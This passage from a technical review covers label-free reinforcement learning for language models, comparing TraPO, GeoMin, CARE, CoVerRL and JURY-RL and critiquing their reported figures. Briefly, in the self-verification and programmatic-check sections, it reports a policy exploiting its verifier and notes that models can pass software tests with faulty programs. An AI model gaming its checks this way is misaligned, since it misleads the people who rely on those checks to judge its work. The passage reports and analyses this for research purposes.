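Like labels fixed before training, true labels do counteract the drift towards one answer for every question. The earlier extension of Ding's theory gives a rough idea of how many are needed. There, $w$ was the shared shift, $a$ the pull of the existing labels and $b$ the push of shifted ones. True labels never shift, so if they cover a fraction $\ell$ of the questions,

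$$\dot w = \big[(1-\ell)\,b - a\big]\,w.$$

The shift decays to zero if $\ell$ exceeds $1 - a/b$, which is 20% for $b = 1.25a$ and 50% for $b = 2a$. Enough labels could therefore stop this drift, not just slow it. However, nobody has measured $a$ and $b$ for a language model, and the runs with 20% random labels still collapsed.

Wang and colleagues also ran majority voting with every question whose vote was wrong excluded from the update, and training stayed stable. This requires all the true answers, so it is useful only as a diagnosis, but it suggests using a small labelled set to find out which votes to leave out.

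### Matching learning curves

TraPO looks for unlabelled questions that the model seems to learn in the same way as labelled ones.

1. In every epoch, the model answers each question eight times. The pass rate of a labelled question is the fraction of correct answers. For an unlabelled question, the vote share takes its place.
2. During a warm-up of several epochs, the algorithm trains only on labelled questions but records the pass rates of all questions. The sequence of pass rates for one question is its trajectory.
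3. After the warm-up, the algorithm averages the labelled trajectories into a reference $\bar T$ and compares each unlabelled trajectory $T_u$ with it by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{TCS}(u) = \frac{T_u \cdot \bar T}{\|T_u\|\,\|\bar T\|}.$$

4. It accepts the 10% of unlabelled questions with the highest similarity, plus any others whose similarity reaches a threshold $\Gamma$.
5. The accepted trajectories join the reference, and the model trains on the labelled questions and the accepted votes. In the formula below, $M(u)$ is 1 for an accepted question and 0 for any other.

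$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labelled}} + \sum_u M(u)\,\mathcal{L}_u$$

The warm-up makes a trajectory more informative than a single vote share. During it, the model has not yet trained on its own votes, so growing agreement on an unlabelled question must come from training on the labelled ones. This growth may mean the model has learned something relevant, but training also tends to make a model more certain in general, including of its wrong answers.

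The following trajectories, invented for illustration, show the difficulty. The labelled average rises from 0.30 to 0.60 over four epochs.

| Unlabelled question | Vote share by epoch | Majority | Similarity | Similarity after subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625, 0.375, 0.75, 0.5 | correct | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.875, 1, 1, 1 | correct | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.375, 0.5, 0.625, 0.75 | wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 |

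(Labelled average: 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6.)

Question C matches perfectly because its vote shares are exactly 1.25 times the labelled average. TraPO would accept it first, even though its majority answer is wrong.

Another problem, visible in the fourth column, is that almost any two trajectories are similar by this measure, because pass rates are never negative. With eight rollouts, a vote share lies between 0.125 and 1. If the labelled average no more than doubles, an inequality by Pólya and Szegő guarantees a similarity of at least 0.47, whatever the vote shares are. Yang and colleagues list a threshold of 0.4 for their main runs. The rule as written would then accept every question and amount to plain mixing, yet the results clearly differ from plain mixing. The program may have computed something else, such as the similarity after subtracting each trajectory's average (last column). A threshold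 of 0.5 would then reject A but still accept C.

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error for unlabelled questions. The bound shrinks as the trajectories come to match the reference and as the average vote share approaches 1. The proof assumes that the vote share estimates the probability of the correct answer, which is false whenever the majority is wrong. The bound is also loose. With eight rollouts, 3,000 questions and 95% confidence, the sampling-error term alone is about 0.85, where the largest possible error is 1.

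### What TraPO gained

Labelling 4,000 questions instead of 1,000 raised the average mathematics score by 3.7 points. TraPO gained 3.2 points by keeping the 1,000 labels and adding 3,000 unlabelled questions. Three repeated runs averaged 42.8% with a spread of 0.4, so the gain is much larger than the variation between runs. The benefit was smaller on DeepMath, another set of mathematics problems. With 2,000 labelled and 6,000 unlabelled questions, TraPO scored 38.7% and plain mixing with majority voting scored 37.2%. Training with true answers to all 8,000 questions scored 39.9%.

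TraPO with 4,000 labels beat training on 45,000 labels on six of nine benchmarks, not on all nine as the abstract claims. It tied on Minerva and scored lower on AIME 2024 (24.3% against 25.1%) and AMC (60.0% against 62.0%). Yang and colleagues took the scores for 45,000 labels from an earlier paper. That training run probably spent less time on each question, since they list only 2.3 times as many hours for 45,000 labelled questions as for 4,000. Comparing TraPO with training on the same 4,000 labels alone is a better test of the method, and in that comparison the 12,000 unlabelled questions added 2.5 points.

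Selection matters more when the unlabelled questions come from another field. Yang and colleagues combined 1,000 labelled mathematics problems with 1,000 unlabelled questions from other subjects. Simply adding the unlabelled questions, with majority voting, produced scores of 35.2% in mathematics and 45.8% in other subjects, below the 39.4% and 52.1% from training on the labelled mathematics problems alone. TraPO scored 41.0% and 56.9%, about one point below training with labels on all 2,000 questions.

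The same test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a weaker result. Unsupervised training collapsed within tens of steps. TraPO kept improving, but its mathematics accuracy rose only from 17.1% to 20.7%, compared with 19.5% for majority voting and 20.2% for training on fully labeled data. In other subjects, every method ended below the model's original 21.1%. Accuracy on GPQA was 0% after every kind of training, including training with true answers, which suggests a problem with the answer format. Yang and colleagues conclude that labels guide the selection well only if training on the labels works well.

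The settings also matter, as these mathematics averages for 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled questions show:

| Setting | Results |
|---|---|
| Share accepted by rank | 10%: 42.6; 30%: 41.7; 50%: 38.5; 100%: 39.2 |
| Threshold $\Gamma$ | 0.1: 39.4; 0.3: 41.9; 0.5: 42.6; 0.7: 39.6 |
| Warm-up in epochs | 2: 39.2; 3: 41.6; 5: 42.6; 8: 43.1; 12: 42.1 |

A poor choice of any one setting removes nearly all of the benefit. Between warm-ups of five and eight epochs, both AIME scores rise by exactly 0.3 points, the other four mathematics scores by exactly 0.6 and the three remaining scores by exactly 0.5. Separate training runs would be unlikely to produce such uniform changes, so the exact figures need some caution.

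### Reading correctness from hidden states

GeoMin comes from largely the same team, which criticizes trajectory matching for rejecting too many correct votes. The average pass rate of the labelled questions rises smoothly, but the pass rate of a single question often fluctuates even when its majority answer is correct, as in question A. Zhu and colleagues compared the accepted votes with the true answers and found that TraPO accepted only 12.3% of the correct votes, and 81.8% of the votes it accepted were correct. For GeoMin, the figures were 88.5% and 89.5%.

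If 600 of 1,000 majority answers were right, TraPO would accept about 74 correct and 16 wrong ones, and GeoMin would accept about 531 correct and 62 wrong ones. TraPO accepts a tenth of the answers by rank alone, and its total of 90 is close to that, so its threshold can have added only a few questions in this test.

GeoMin uses the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer of the network computes for every token. It takes the vector at the last token of each rollout and keeps only its direction $z$, a vector of length 1. For each layer, it fits one distribution to the correct labelled rollouts ($c=1$) and another to the incorrect ones ($c=0$):

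$$f(z \mid \mu_c, \kappa_c) = C_d(\kappa_c)\,\exp(\kappa_c\,\mu_c^\top z).$$

This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere. $\mu_c$ is the average direction, $\kappa_c$ measures how tightly the vectors cluster around it, and $C_d$ is a normalizing factor. The algorithm uses the fitted distributions to compute an affinity $\rho(z,c)$, which is high if $z$ points in a direction typical of rollouts of class $c$.

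Training has two stages because the two distributions overlap in an untrained model. For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on labelled questions. The method triples all advantages for a question if an incorrect rollout lies nearer to the correct direction than a correct rollout does, or if a correct rollout lies nearer to the incorrect direction than an incorrect one does. This concentrates training on questions where the hidden states don't yet separate correct from incorrect rollouts.

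For the remaining 300 steps, unlabelled questions join the training. The algorithm takes the 10% of layers that separate the labelled rollouts best and gives each majority vote the score

$$s = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \sigma_k \sum_{l} \big[\rho(z_k^{(l)},1) - \rho(z_k^{(l)},0)\big],$$

where $l$ runs over the chosen layers and $\sigma_k$ is +1 for rollouts that give the majority answer and −1 for the others. The score is high if the majority rollouts resemble correct ones and the minority rollouts resemble incorrect ones. Suppose the inner sum is +1 for every correct rollout and −1 for every incorrect one. A correct majority of five out of eight scores +1. A wrong majority of five with a correct minority of three scores −1. If the other three are wrong too, the score is −0.25. The algorithm then fits two bell curves to the scores and accepts a vote if it more probably belongs to the higher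 one.

This score can detect when a confident majority is wrong, which a rule based on vote shares cannot do. It can do so only if the hidden states for that error look like those for other errors. If the model applies a misconception as fluently as a correct method, the score might miss the error, and the average precision does not measure how often this happens.

Zhu and colleagues tested GeoMin on Qwen3-8B-Base with hard DeepMath problems, a tenth of them labelled:

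| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, no labels | 42.7 | 67.0 |
| Plain mixing with majority voting | 43.2 | 67.8 |
| TraPO | 43.8 | 67.2 |
| GeoMin without unlabelled questions | 46.2 | 67.0 |
| GeoMin | 47.9 | 69.5 |
| True answers to all questions | 46.7 | 70.0 |

The fourth row, calculated from the ablation, is the most informative. Training on the labelled tenth alone came within half a point of full labelling in mathematics and beat TraPO by 2.4 points. Selecting votes added another 1.7 points. The lead over full labelling also comes partly from the tripled advantages, which the fully labelled run did not have. A run on the labelled tenth with ordinary GRPO would show how much the reweighting contributes, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

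GeoMin reached its best checkpoint in 13.4 hours, while TraPO took 28.7 hours because it generates rollouts for unlabelled questions throughout its warm-up without training on them. On two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, GeoMin beat TraPO by 3.1 and 6.2 points in mathematics. On the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, TraPO scored 39.1%, below the 40.8% for plain mixing with majority voting.

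### Choosing which questions to label

TraPO and GeoMin start with a fixed labelled set. Wang and colleagues instead let the algorithm request labels during training, a setting they call RLAVR (reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards). They measure the value of a label by how much it would change the update, using the corrective advantage gap $\|A - \tilde A\|$, where $A$ is the vector of advantages under the true answer and $\tilde A$ is the vector under the majority answer.

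In one example with eight rollouts, two answer 3, two answer 4, one answers 6, one answers 10 and two give no answer. The vote picks 3, so the two rollouts that answered 3 get an advantage of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58. The correct answer is 6, which would give one rollout +2.65 and the rest −0.38. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of advantages is 4.41.

The gap depends only on three counts. If $m$ of $G$ rollouts give a wrong majority answer and $k \ge 1$ give the correct one, the GRPO formula yields

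$$\|A - \tilde A\|^2 = 2G\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{m\,k}{(G-m)(G-k)}}\right).$$

| Wrong majority | Correct | Other wrong | Gap | Effect of a true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 5.66 | Reverses the update |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 4.88 | Redirects it to the correct rollout |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 2.83 | Cancels it |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

A label therefore helps most when the majority is wrong but some rollouts are right. If no rollout is correct, the label can only keep training from reinforcing a wrong answer, and it has no effect when all eight rollouts agree on that answer.

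Wang and colleagues relate the gap to the angle between the true gradient and the pseudo-label gradient. If the gradients of different rollouts are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine of that angle is exactly $1 - \|A-\tilde A\|^2/2G$, or −0.22 in the example. In general, they prove only an upper limit on the cosine, which weakens as the rollout gradients move further from that case. With a condition number of 10, the limit for the same example is 0.73, so a large gap doesn't always mean the updates conflict.

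Computing the gap requires the true answer, so their method, CARE, predicts it. Two small neural networks receive the hidden states, the response lengths, the sizes of the answer groups and the share of valid answers. At each step, the algorithm

1. uses the first network to estimate how likely each vote is to be right, and keeps the most reliable 25% (10% for the smallest model), multiplying their advantages by that probability;
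2. uses the second network to predict how many minority rollouts are correct for the remaining questions, and from this the expected gap;
3. requests true answers for the questions with the largest expected gaps, up to 20% of the batch;
4. leaves out the rest, and updates both networks with the new answers.

Out of 64 questions, this usually means that 16 are trained on votes, 13 are trained on true answers, and 35 have no influence. The next table gives average accuracy in percent with a 20% budget. "Random labels" is plain mixing. "Largest true gap" uses full knowledge of the answers to select which questions to label, but trains on the votes for all the others. The puzzles involve knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie.

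| Model and task | Majority voting | Random labels | Largest true gap | CARE | Ground-truth training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, mathematics | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 32.0 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 36.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct, mathematics | 26.3 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 30.1 | 30.1 |
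| Qwen3-4B-Base, puzzles | 26.3 | 29.6 | 71.4 | 85.3 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, puzzles | 9.4 | 10.5 | 82.9 | 91.0 | 92.7 |

On mathematics, CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between majority voting and ground-truth training for the Qwen models, and all of it for Phi. The effect was much larger on the puzzles, where majority voting left the 8-billion-parameter model below its untrained accuracy of 12.4%.

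CARE beat even selection based on the true gaps, so leaving out doubtful votes must matter at least as much as choosing the best labels. Other runs support this, since each competing selection rule did better when Wang and colleagues dropped the votes and trained only on the labelled questions. But on every Qwen model, CARE did worse without its votes, so votes help if they are filtered well enough.

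The 20% budget applies to each batch, so the runs, which passed twice through DAPO's 17,398 questions, requested about 7,000 answers. If the second pass selected different questions from the first, 40% of the dataset ended up with labels rather than 20%. The answers already existed in the experiments, but in practice training would have to wait at each step for someone to answer 13 new questions. Labelling a few hundred at a time would be easier, though the predictions would then be somewhat out of date.

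### How many answers, and to which questions

Yang and colleagues varied both the size of the dataset and the share of it that was labeled. The table shows TraPO's average mathematics scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last column shows scores from ordinary training on true answers.

| Questions in total | 12.5% labelled | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 39.1 | 39.4 |
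| 2,000 | 40.7 | 41.0 | 41.5 | – |
| 4,000 | 41.7 | 42.6 | 43.8 | 43.1 |
| 16,000 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 45.9 | – |

With 1,000 questions, labelling 125 did as well as labelling all of them. With 16,000 questions, doubling the labels from 2,000 to 4,000 added 1.5 points, but doubling them again added only 0.3. Adding questions helped more consistently than adding labels. This is a favourable case because the model specializes in mathematics, and Rahman and colleagues found that such models tolerate many wrong labels.

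GeoMin's returns diminished similarly, with accuracy of 44.2% when 1% of the questions were labelled, 46.9% at 5%, 47.9% at 10% and 48.4% at 20%. CARE needed more labels, matching ground-truth training on Qwen3-1.7B-Base only with a budget of 40%. The three studies used different models, questions and training lengths, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Labelling 5% to 10% of the questions seems a reasonable starting point if most majority answers are right, and 20% to 40% if many are wrong. For a small dataset, a few hundred labels are a safer minimum than a percentage.

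Judging a filter and training a model call for labels on different questions. To judge a filter, the labelled questions should be a random sample of the unlabelled pool, because a sample of easy or doubtful ones would bias the estimate of how often the filter's accepted votes are right. CARE's networks learn mostly from questions that the algorithm already flags as unreliable, so adding labels on some randomly chosen questions might improve them. For training, the most useful labels are on questions where the answers are split and the majority is probably wrong. None of these experiments tests whether labels on easy questions can be used to validate votes on much harder ones.

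Simply mixing majority votes into the training data often does no better than training on the labelled questions alone, so it is worth running that baseline first. A filter that selects which votes to use can then be tested on labelled questions whose answers it has not seen. With 200 such questions, a filter that accepts 60% leaves 120 votes to check, and a measured precision of 80% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A filter that accepts only 10% leaves 20 votes and, at the same precision, a margin of about 18 points, which is too wide to tell whether the filter is better than accepting every majority vote.

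## Checking the majority answer with a verifier

If checking an answer is easier than finding it, a verifier can also screen majority answers without knowing the correct ones. Training then rewards the majority answer only if the verifier accepts it. This can deny reward to a wrong answer even when the vote is unanimous, which no threshold on the vote can do.

Suppose that a share $q$ of the majority answers is right, and that the verifier accepts right answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

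$$\frac{q\,t}{q\,t + (1-q)\,f}.$$

If 60% of majority answers are correct ($q = 0.6$) and the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers ($t = 0.95$), then 74% of the accepted answers are correct when the verifier accepts half of the wrong ones ($f = 0.5$), and 93% are correct when it accepts a tenth of them ($f = 0.1$). If $f$ equals $t$, the verifier adds nothing. $f$ depends largely on how independent the verifier is of the model that made the error. From least to most independent, the verifier can be the model's own judgement, a verifier trained alongside the model, a program that tests the answer, or a formal proof.

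### The model's own judgement

An untrained model can be very lenient when it checks its own answers. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had models check their own solutions, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base judged only 11.7% of its attempts at AIME 2024 correctly. Only 3.8% of its attempts were right, which suggests that it accepted about nine in ten of the wrong ones. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was stricter and judged 55.8% correctly.

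He et al. tested self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle that is much easier to check than to solve. The player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 make 100 as 25 × (7 − 3). They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. The model checked each of its own expressions and earned a reward when its verdict was "True", without a majority vote. Both models reached much higher validation accuracy than with a certainty reward.

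He and colleagues do not make clear how they used the true scoring function, a short program that evaluates the expression. They write that they used it to compute reward scores, and the sentence covers all their runs. But they also call the self-verification reward the proxy reward used during training, and its agreement with the true reward was far from perfect. The true function therefore most likely supplied the reward only in the comparison run with true rewards, and measured accuracy in the self-verification run.

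Reward accuracy dipped around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting the verifier. It then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising. A better policy can raise reward accuracy even if the verifier stays the same, so the recovery does not prove that the verifier improved. For example, if a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, reward accuracy is 55% when the policy solves 30% of the puzzles and 75% when it solves 70%. The rising true reward is stronger evidence that the model learned to solve the puzzles.

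The result also depended on the model and the prompt. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two verification prompts. That prompt told the model not to look for a new expression and to reject anything that was empty or contained words, and this rejection rule may have blocked an easy exploit. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B learned with both prompts, improving from above 60% to over 80%. He et al. conclude that instruction following is the key to self-verification. However, the two models also differ in their reasoning training, so comparing them doesn't show which difference caused the result.

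### A verifier trained on the votes

Pan and colleagues train a single model to generate solutions and to verify them. For each question, their method, CoVerRL,

1. samples 32 solutions and finds the majority answer;
2. has the model check up to eight of the majority solutions step by step, and drops the question unless more than half of the verdicts are "correct";
3. takes a solution with the least common answer and has the model check it equally often;
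4. rewards the verdict "correct" for the majority solutions and "wrong" for the rare one;
5. has the model write six revisions whenever a verdict is "wrong", and rewards those that give the majority answer;
6. updates the model on the solutions, verdicts and revisions together.

The fourth step trains the verifier without known answers. The training targets are noisy, but the rarest answer is usually wrong and the majority answer is right more often than not. The model can therefore learn what sound reasoning looks like from many questions and apply that to a question where the majority is wrong. But training never directly teaches it to reject a wrong majority. If a wrong majority passes the filter, the model is rewarded for calling it correct, and otherwise the model doesn't train on that question.

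With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the filter rejected about 22% of the wrong majority answers early in training and nearly 50% later, while discarding only about 5% of the correct ones. The accuracy of the retained labels rose from 75% to 88%, while label accuracy under TTRL stayed around 70%. At the later rejection rates, 88% accuracy after filtering implies about 79% before it, so roughly half of the 18-point lead over TTRL came from more accurate majority answers rather than from the filter.

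The next table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA. For the last column, the model could check its answer and revise it once.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | CoVerRL, first answer | CoVerRL, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4 | 33.1 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

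The gains of 4.7 to 5.9 points in the abstract are for revised answers, which take extra computation at test time. First answers improve by 2.7 to 3.8 points. Pan and colleagues do not compare their method with ground-truth training. The method uses about 2,200 to 2,500 training samples per step, moderately more than TTRL's 2,048.

In the ablations on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the first-answer average fell to 34.6% without the filter. It fell to 33.4%, almost the same as TTRL, when the verifier received no training, so the model's untrained judgement was nearly useless as a filter here. The average also fell to 34.4% with the ordinary clipping limit instead of the higher one. TTRL collapsed when Pan and colleagues tried it with the higher limit.

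The verifier can collapse too. When Pan and colleagues trained a model with an existing self-correction method, using majority votes as labels, the verifier came to reject every solution, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. They attribute this to an imbalance between examples of right and wrong answers, although that run also used a different training algorithm. In another run, without extended reasoning, the verdicts shrank from over 500 tokens to a single stock sentence, and verification became much less accurate.

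CoVerRL also doesn't rule out the model giving the same answer to every question. If all 32 solutions to a question give the answer 0, there is no rare answer to serve as a negative example, and only the verifier's earlier training can stop the model from accepting 0. The published runs lasted two passes through MATH, or about 230 steps, too few to show whether that training would stop it.

### Checks that a program can run

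A program can test the answer without relying on the model's judgement. Several tasks described by He and colleagues allow such a check. In LADDER (2025), Simonds and Yoshiyama train a model on indefinite integrals, which are hard to find but easy to check numerically. If a model proposes $x\sin x + \cos x$ as the integral of $x\cos x$, a program can compare the slope of the first function with the value of the second at a few points. Software tests and the true scoring function for Countdown are also checks of this kind. The Countdown function needs only the numbers and the target, so the comparison run with true rewards used no known solutions either. For a real Countdown project, this function would be a better choice than self-verification.

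He et al. argue that such checks remain reliable however good the model becomes. This is true if the check covers everything the question asks. Software tests rarely do, and a model can learn to pass them with a faulty program. Checking a word problem also requires translating the question into a program. If the model that answered the question also writes the program, it may misread the question in the same way both times, and the program will then confirm the wrong answer.

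### Proving the majority answer

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, use formal proof, the most rigorous of these checks. Their verifier is based on Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks every step of a proof. It uses three further language models, each with 32 billion parameters:

1. One model translates the question and its majority answer into a formal statement, in up to eight attempts.
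2. Another compares the translations with the original and selects one that seems faithful.
3. A third tries up to 16 times to write a proof, which Lean then checks.

If a proof succeeds, rollouts with the majority answer earn 1 and the others 0, as under majority voting. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the answer may be wrong, the translation may have failed, or the proof may be too difficult. In this case the algorithm uses a fallback reward called ResZero. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's vote share. For a minority rollout, let $z_i$ be the fraction of the other minority rollouts that share its answer, and $\bar z$ the average of these fractions. The reward is

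$$r_i = c\,\alpha^2 + \begin{cases} -c\,\alpha & \text{if rollout } i \text{ gives the majority answer,} \\ \alpha\,(z_i - \bar z) & \text{if it does not,} \end{cases}$$

with $c = 0.01$. The rewards always add up to zero.

In the earlier vote, the wrong answer A beat the correct answer B by six rollouts to five. If the proof of A fails, the advantages are −0.05 for A, +1.16 for B, −0.46 for C and −2.08 for the single rollouts for D and E. The fallback hardly penalizes A, and is in effect a second vote among the minority answers, which B wins in this case.

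The second vote often can't select a correct answer because no rollout in the group has one. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, this was true of 78% to 85% of the groups with a wrong majority. The fallback can also penalize correct answers that the verifier failed to prove. If seven of eight rollouts are correct but unproved, each of the seven gets an advantage of −0.38 and the wrong one gets +2.65.

This second problem probably grows during training. The verifier accepted 88.0% of correct majority answers, and the share of majority answers that were correct rose from 50.9% to 67.9% in 400 steps. If the acceptance rate stayed the same, the majority answer was correct in about 13% of the fallback cases at the start and 28% at the end. Trying to prove the negation of each statement might help, since it could separate refuted answers from unproved ones, but Chen and colleagues report no such test.

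#### Scores

Chen and colleagues trained three models on MATH for six epochs. The table shows accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. "Judge" means Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct decided whether each response was right, and "72B answers" means the same model supplied the labels by solving the questions.

| Model | Untrained | Majority voting | Judge | 72B answers | JURY-RL | Ground-truth training |
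|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.2 | 34.9 | 37.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.6 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 46.9 | 48.4 |

(These averages come from the individual benchmark scores. A summary table in the paper puts JURY-RL 1.5 points ahead of ground-truth training on Qwen2.5-7B, but the individual scores put it 1.5 points behind.)

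JURY-RL beat majority voting on all three models and came close to ground-truth training. But taking answers directly from a larger model worked about as well on two of the three, without any proofs. JURY-RL had a clearer advantage in the variety of its answers, with an average pass@k 1.6 to 4.1 points above ground-truth training and 2.5 to 6.9 points above majority voting.

The test-time experiments give more evidence about collapse. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on the questions of AIME 2024 and AMC, its accuracy under majority voting rose slightly and then fell below its starting level, while under JURY-RL it kept improving over 400 steps. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 49.8% over five benchmarks with JURY-RL and 46.2% with majority voting.

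To test the fallback, Chen and colleagues replaced it with other rewards. These averages cover nine benchmarks, including programming and general knowledge:

| Reward when no proof succeeds | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Zero for every rollout | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Reward for a random answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| Reward for the majority answer | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
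| Majority voting without a verifier | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |

The last two rows should agree, because rewarding the majority answer whether or not a proof succeeds is majority voting, yet the scores differ by up to 7.3 points. Chen and colleagues interpret the gap as harm from rewarding unverified answers, but both runs reward them equally. Either the runs differed in some way that Chen and colleagues don't describe, or repeated runs vary widely, perhaps because one had collapsed further than the other. ResZero's lead of 0.7 to 1.9 points over a zero reward is therefore uncertain.

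#### Cost

An ordinary training step with Qwen2.5-7B took about 100 seconds. Verifying 128 new answers added about 200 seconds, compared with 80 for the judge. The added time falls later in training because the program stores its results and the same answers recur.

Fewer proof attempts might also be enough. A single attempt proved only about 30% of the right answers, while 16 attempts proved nearly 90%, yet the final accuracy was similar. Checking the second and third most common answers as well brought no improvement.

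### Shared errors and faulty translations

The published figures allow a rough comparison of how many wrong answers each verifier accepts. The rates for the judge and Lean are calculated from their precision and recall, assuming that 50.9% of the majority answers were right, as at the start of the Qwen2.5-7B run. The last column applies the formula from the start of this section to a set in which 60% of the majority answers are right.

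| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVerRL, early in training | 95% | 78% | 65% |
| CoVerRL, late in training | 95% | 50% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge | 96% | 32% | 82% |
| Lean with three helper models | 88% | 17% | 89% |

The order follows how independent each verifier is from the trained model, but the larger verifiers are also more capable, and the two studies used different models.

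One of Pan and colleagues' examples shows how a verifier can repeat the generator's error. The problem is to find the angle between two lines, which is 90°. The generator makes a sign error in one direction vector, calculates an angle of about 115° and then answers 120°. The verifier copies the sign error and rejects the answer only because 120° doesn't match the faulty calculation. If the generator had answered 115°, the verifier would probably have accepted it.

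A Lean proof cannot contain such a slip, but it may prove the wrong statement. For instance, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so "3 − 5 = 0" is a theorem if the translation treats the numbers as natural. When the translator produces no usable statement, the only effect is to trigger the fallback. Chen and colleagues argue that translation failures are harmless for this reason, but their argument does not cover a plausible statement with a different meaning. Of the answers their verifier accepted, 15.5% were wrong. At step 400, it accepted 70.7% of the majority answers, although only 67.9% were right.

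Errors that the verifier accepts may also accumulate during training. If its precision and recall stayed constant, it accepted 17% of wrong majority answers at the start and 34% at step 400. Such a rise would be expected because training discourages the wrong answers that the verifier rejects and reinforces those it accepts. Testing the verifier repeatedly on labelled questions would reveal any such rise.

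### Tasks without a cheap check

Formal proof is available only for questions that can be stated formally. In mathematics, the translation model produced a valid formal statement for 97.1% of the problems in miniF2F, a benchmark for formal proof, but for only 66.7% of those in AIME 2025. Valid statements are therefore missing most often for hard questions, where wrong majorities are also most common. An essay or a medical judgement usually contains nothing to prove or execute, so the only check left is the judgement of the model itself or of another model. If a verifier never accepts anything, JURY-RL trains entirely on its fallback, which contains no information about correctness beyond the votes.

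### When verification is still label-free

All these methods are label-free because they compute rewards without known answers to the training questions. CoVerRL and self-verification use only the model's own outputs, so their rewards are intrinsic. A program that enforces a puzzle's rules is external, but one program can check answers to every puzzle of that type, and nobody has to solve the puzzles first.

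JURY-RL, however, relies on three helper models much larger than the models in its main experiments. Part of its gain may therefore come from knowledge the helpers learned from other data, some of it labelled. The fairest comparison is with using a larger model's answers directly, as in the table above. If people have to write or correct the formal statement for each question, or write its software tests, the scheme again needs human work on every question, even if nobody writes an answer.

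## Detecting collapse without answers and deciding when to stop

A verifier and the other safeguards described so far can become less reliable during training, so someone has to watch each run and decide when to stop it. The training reward cannot serve as an alarm, even though every training program logs it.

Under majority voting, rollouts that give the majority answer earn 1 and all others earn 0, so a question's average reward equals the majority's vote share. If a model has settled on one answer to each of 100 questions and 60 of those answers are right, its reward is 1.0 and its accuracy is 60%. A model that answers "1" to every question also has a reward of 1.0, with an accuracy of perhaps 2%. Nor does the reward move in a consistent direction during collapse. It jumped when accuracy collapsed in the run by Shafayat and colleagues, whereas Bai and colleagues describe a reward that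 rose at first and then crashed together with accuracy.

The reward is more informative when a separate teacher supplies the labels. If the policy's vote share then rises while its reward falls, the policy is moving away from the teacher's answers.

### Signals that need no labels

Several other quantities are available without answers. The last column of the table compares their timing with the fall in accuracy.

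| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Loss of variety in the answers | Whether the winning answers are right | Rises throughout, may jump at collapse |
| Entropy | Early overconfidence, or random text | Fluent but wrong reasoning | Often falls early, in good runs too |
| Response length | Answers without reasoning, or padding | A stock answer after normal working | Depends on the reward |
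| Repetition | Padding with predictable text | The same stock answer | No clear lead |
| KL divergence from the start | A large departure from the original model | Wrong answers the model already preferred | Jumps as accuracy falls |
| One answer shared by many questions | Collapse to a constant answer | A different wrong answer to each question | Should lead, but untested |
| Changes of the majority answer | Votes that are still open | Whether they settle on the right answer | Peaks before accuracy falls |

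A high vote share is normal at the end of a successful run on a small set. After test-time training on AIME 2024, Shafayat and colleagues found that the model gave a single response to nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high.

Entropy needs both a lower and an upper limit. Bai and colleagues saw entropy drop sharply early in majority-vote training, but the model still improved considerably before it collapsed, so stopping at the first drop could lose most of the gain. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote almost random text, so a lower limit alone would have missed the collapse.

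Tracking response length and repetition is most useful with certainty rewards, where it can reveal the shortening and padding that He and colleagues observed. Under majority voting, a drop in length may be harmless, as it was early in the EVOL-RL runs. Neither measure would have revealed the failure of the model that calculated the mass of sucrose correctly but then answered 0.

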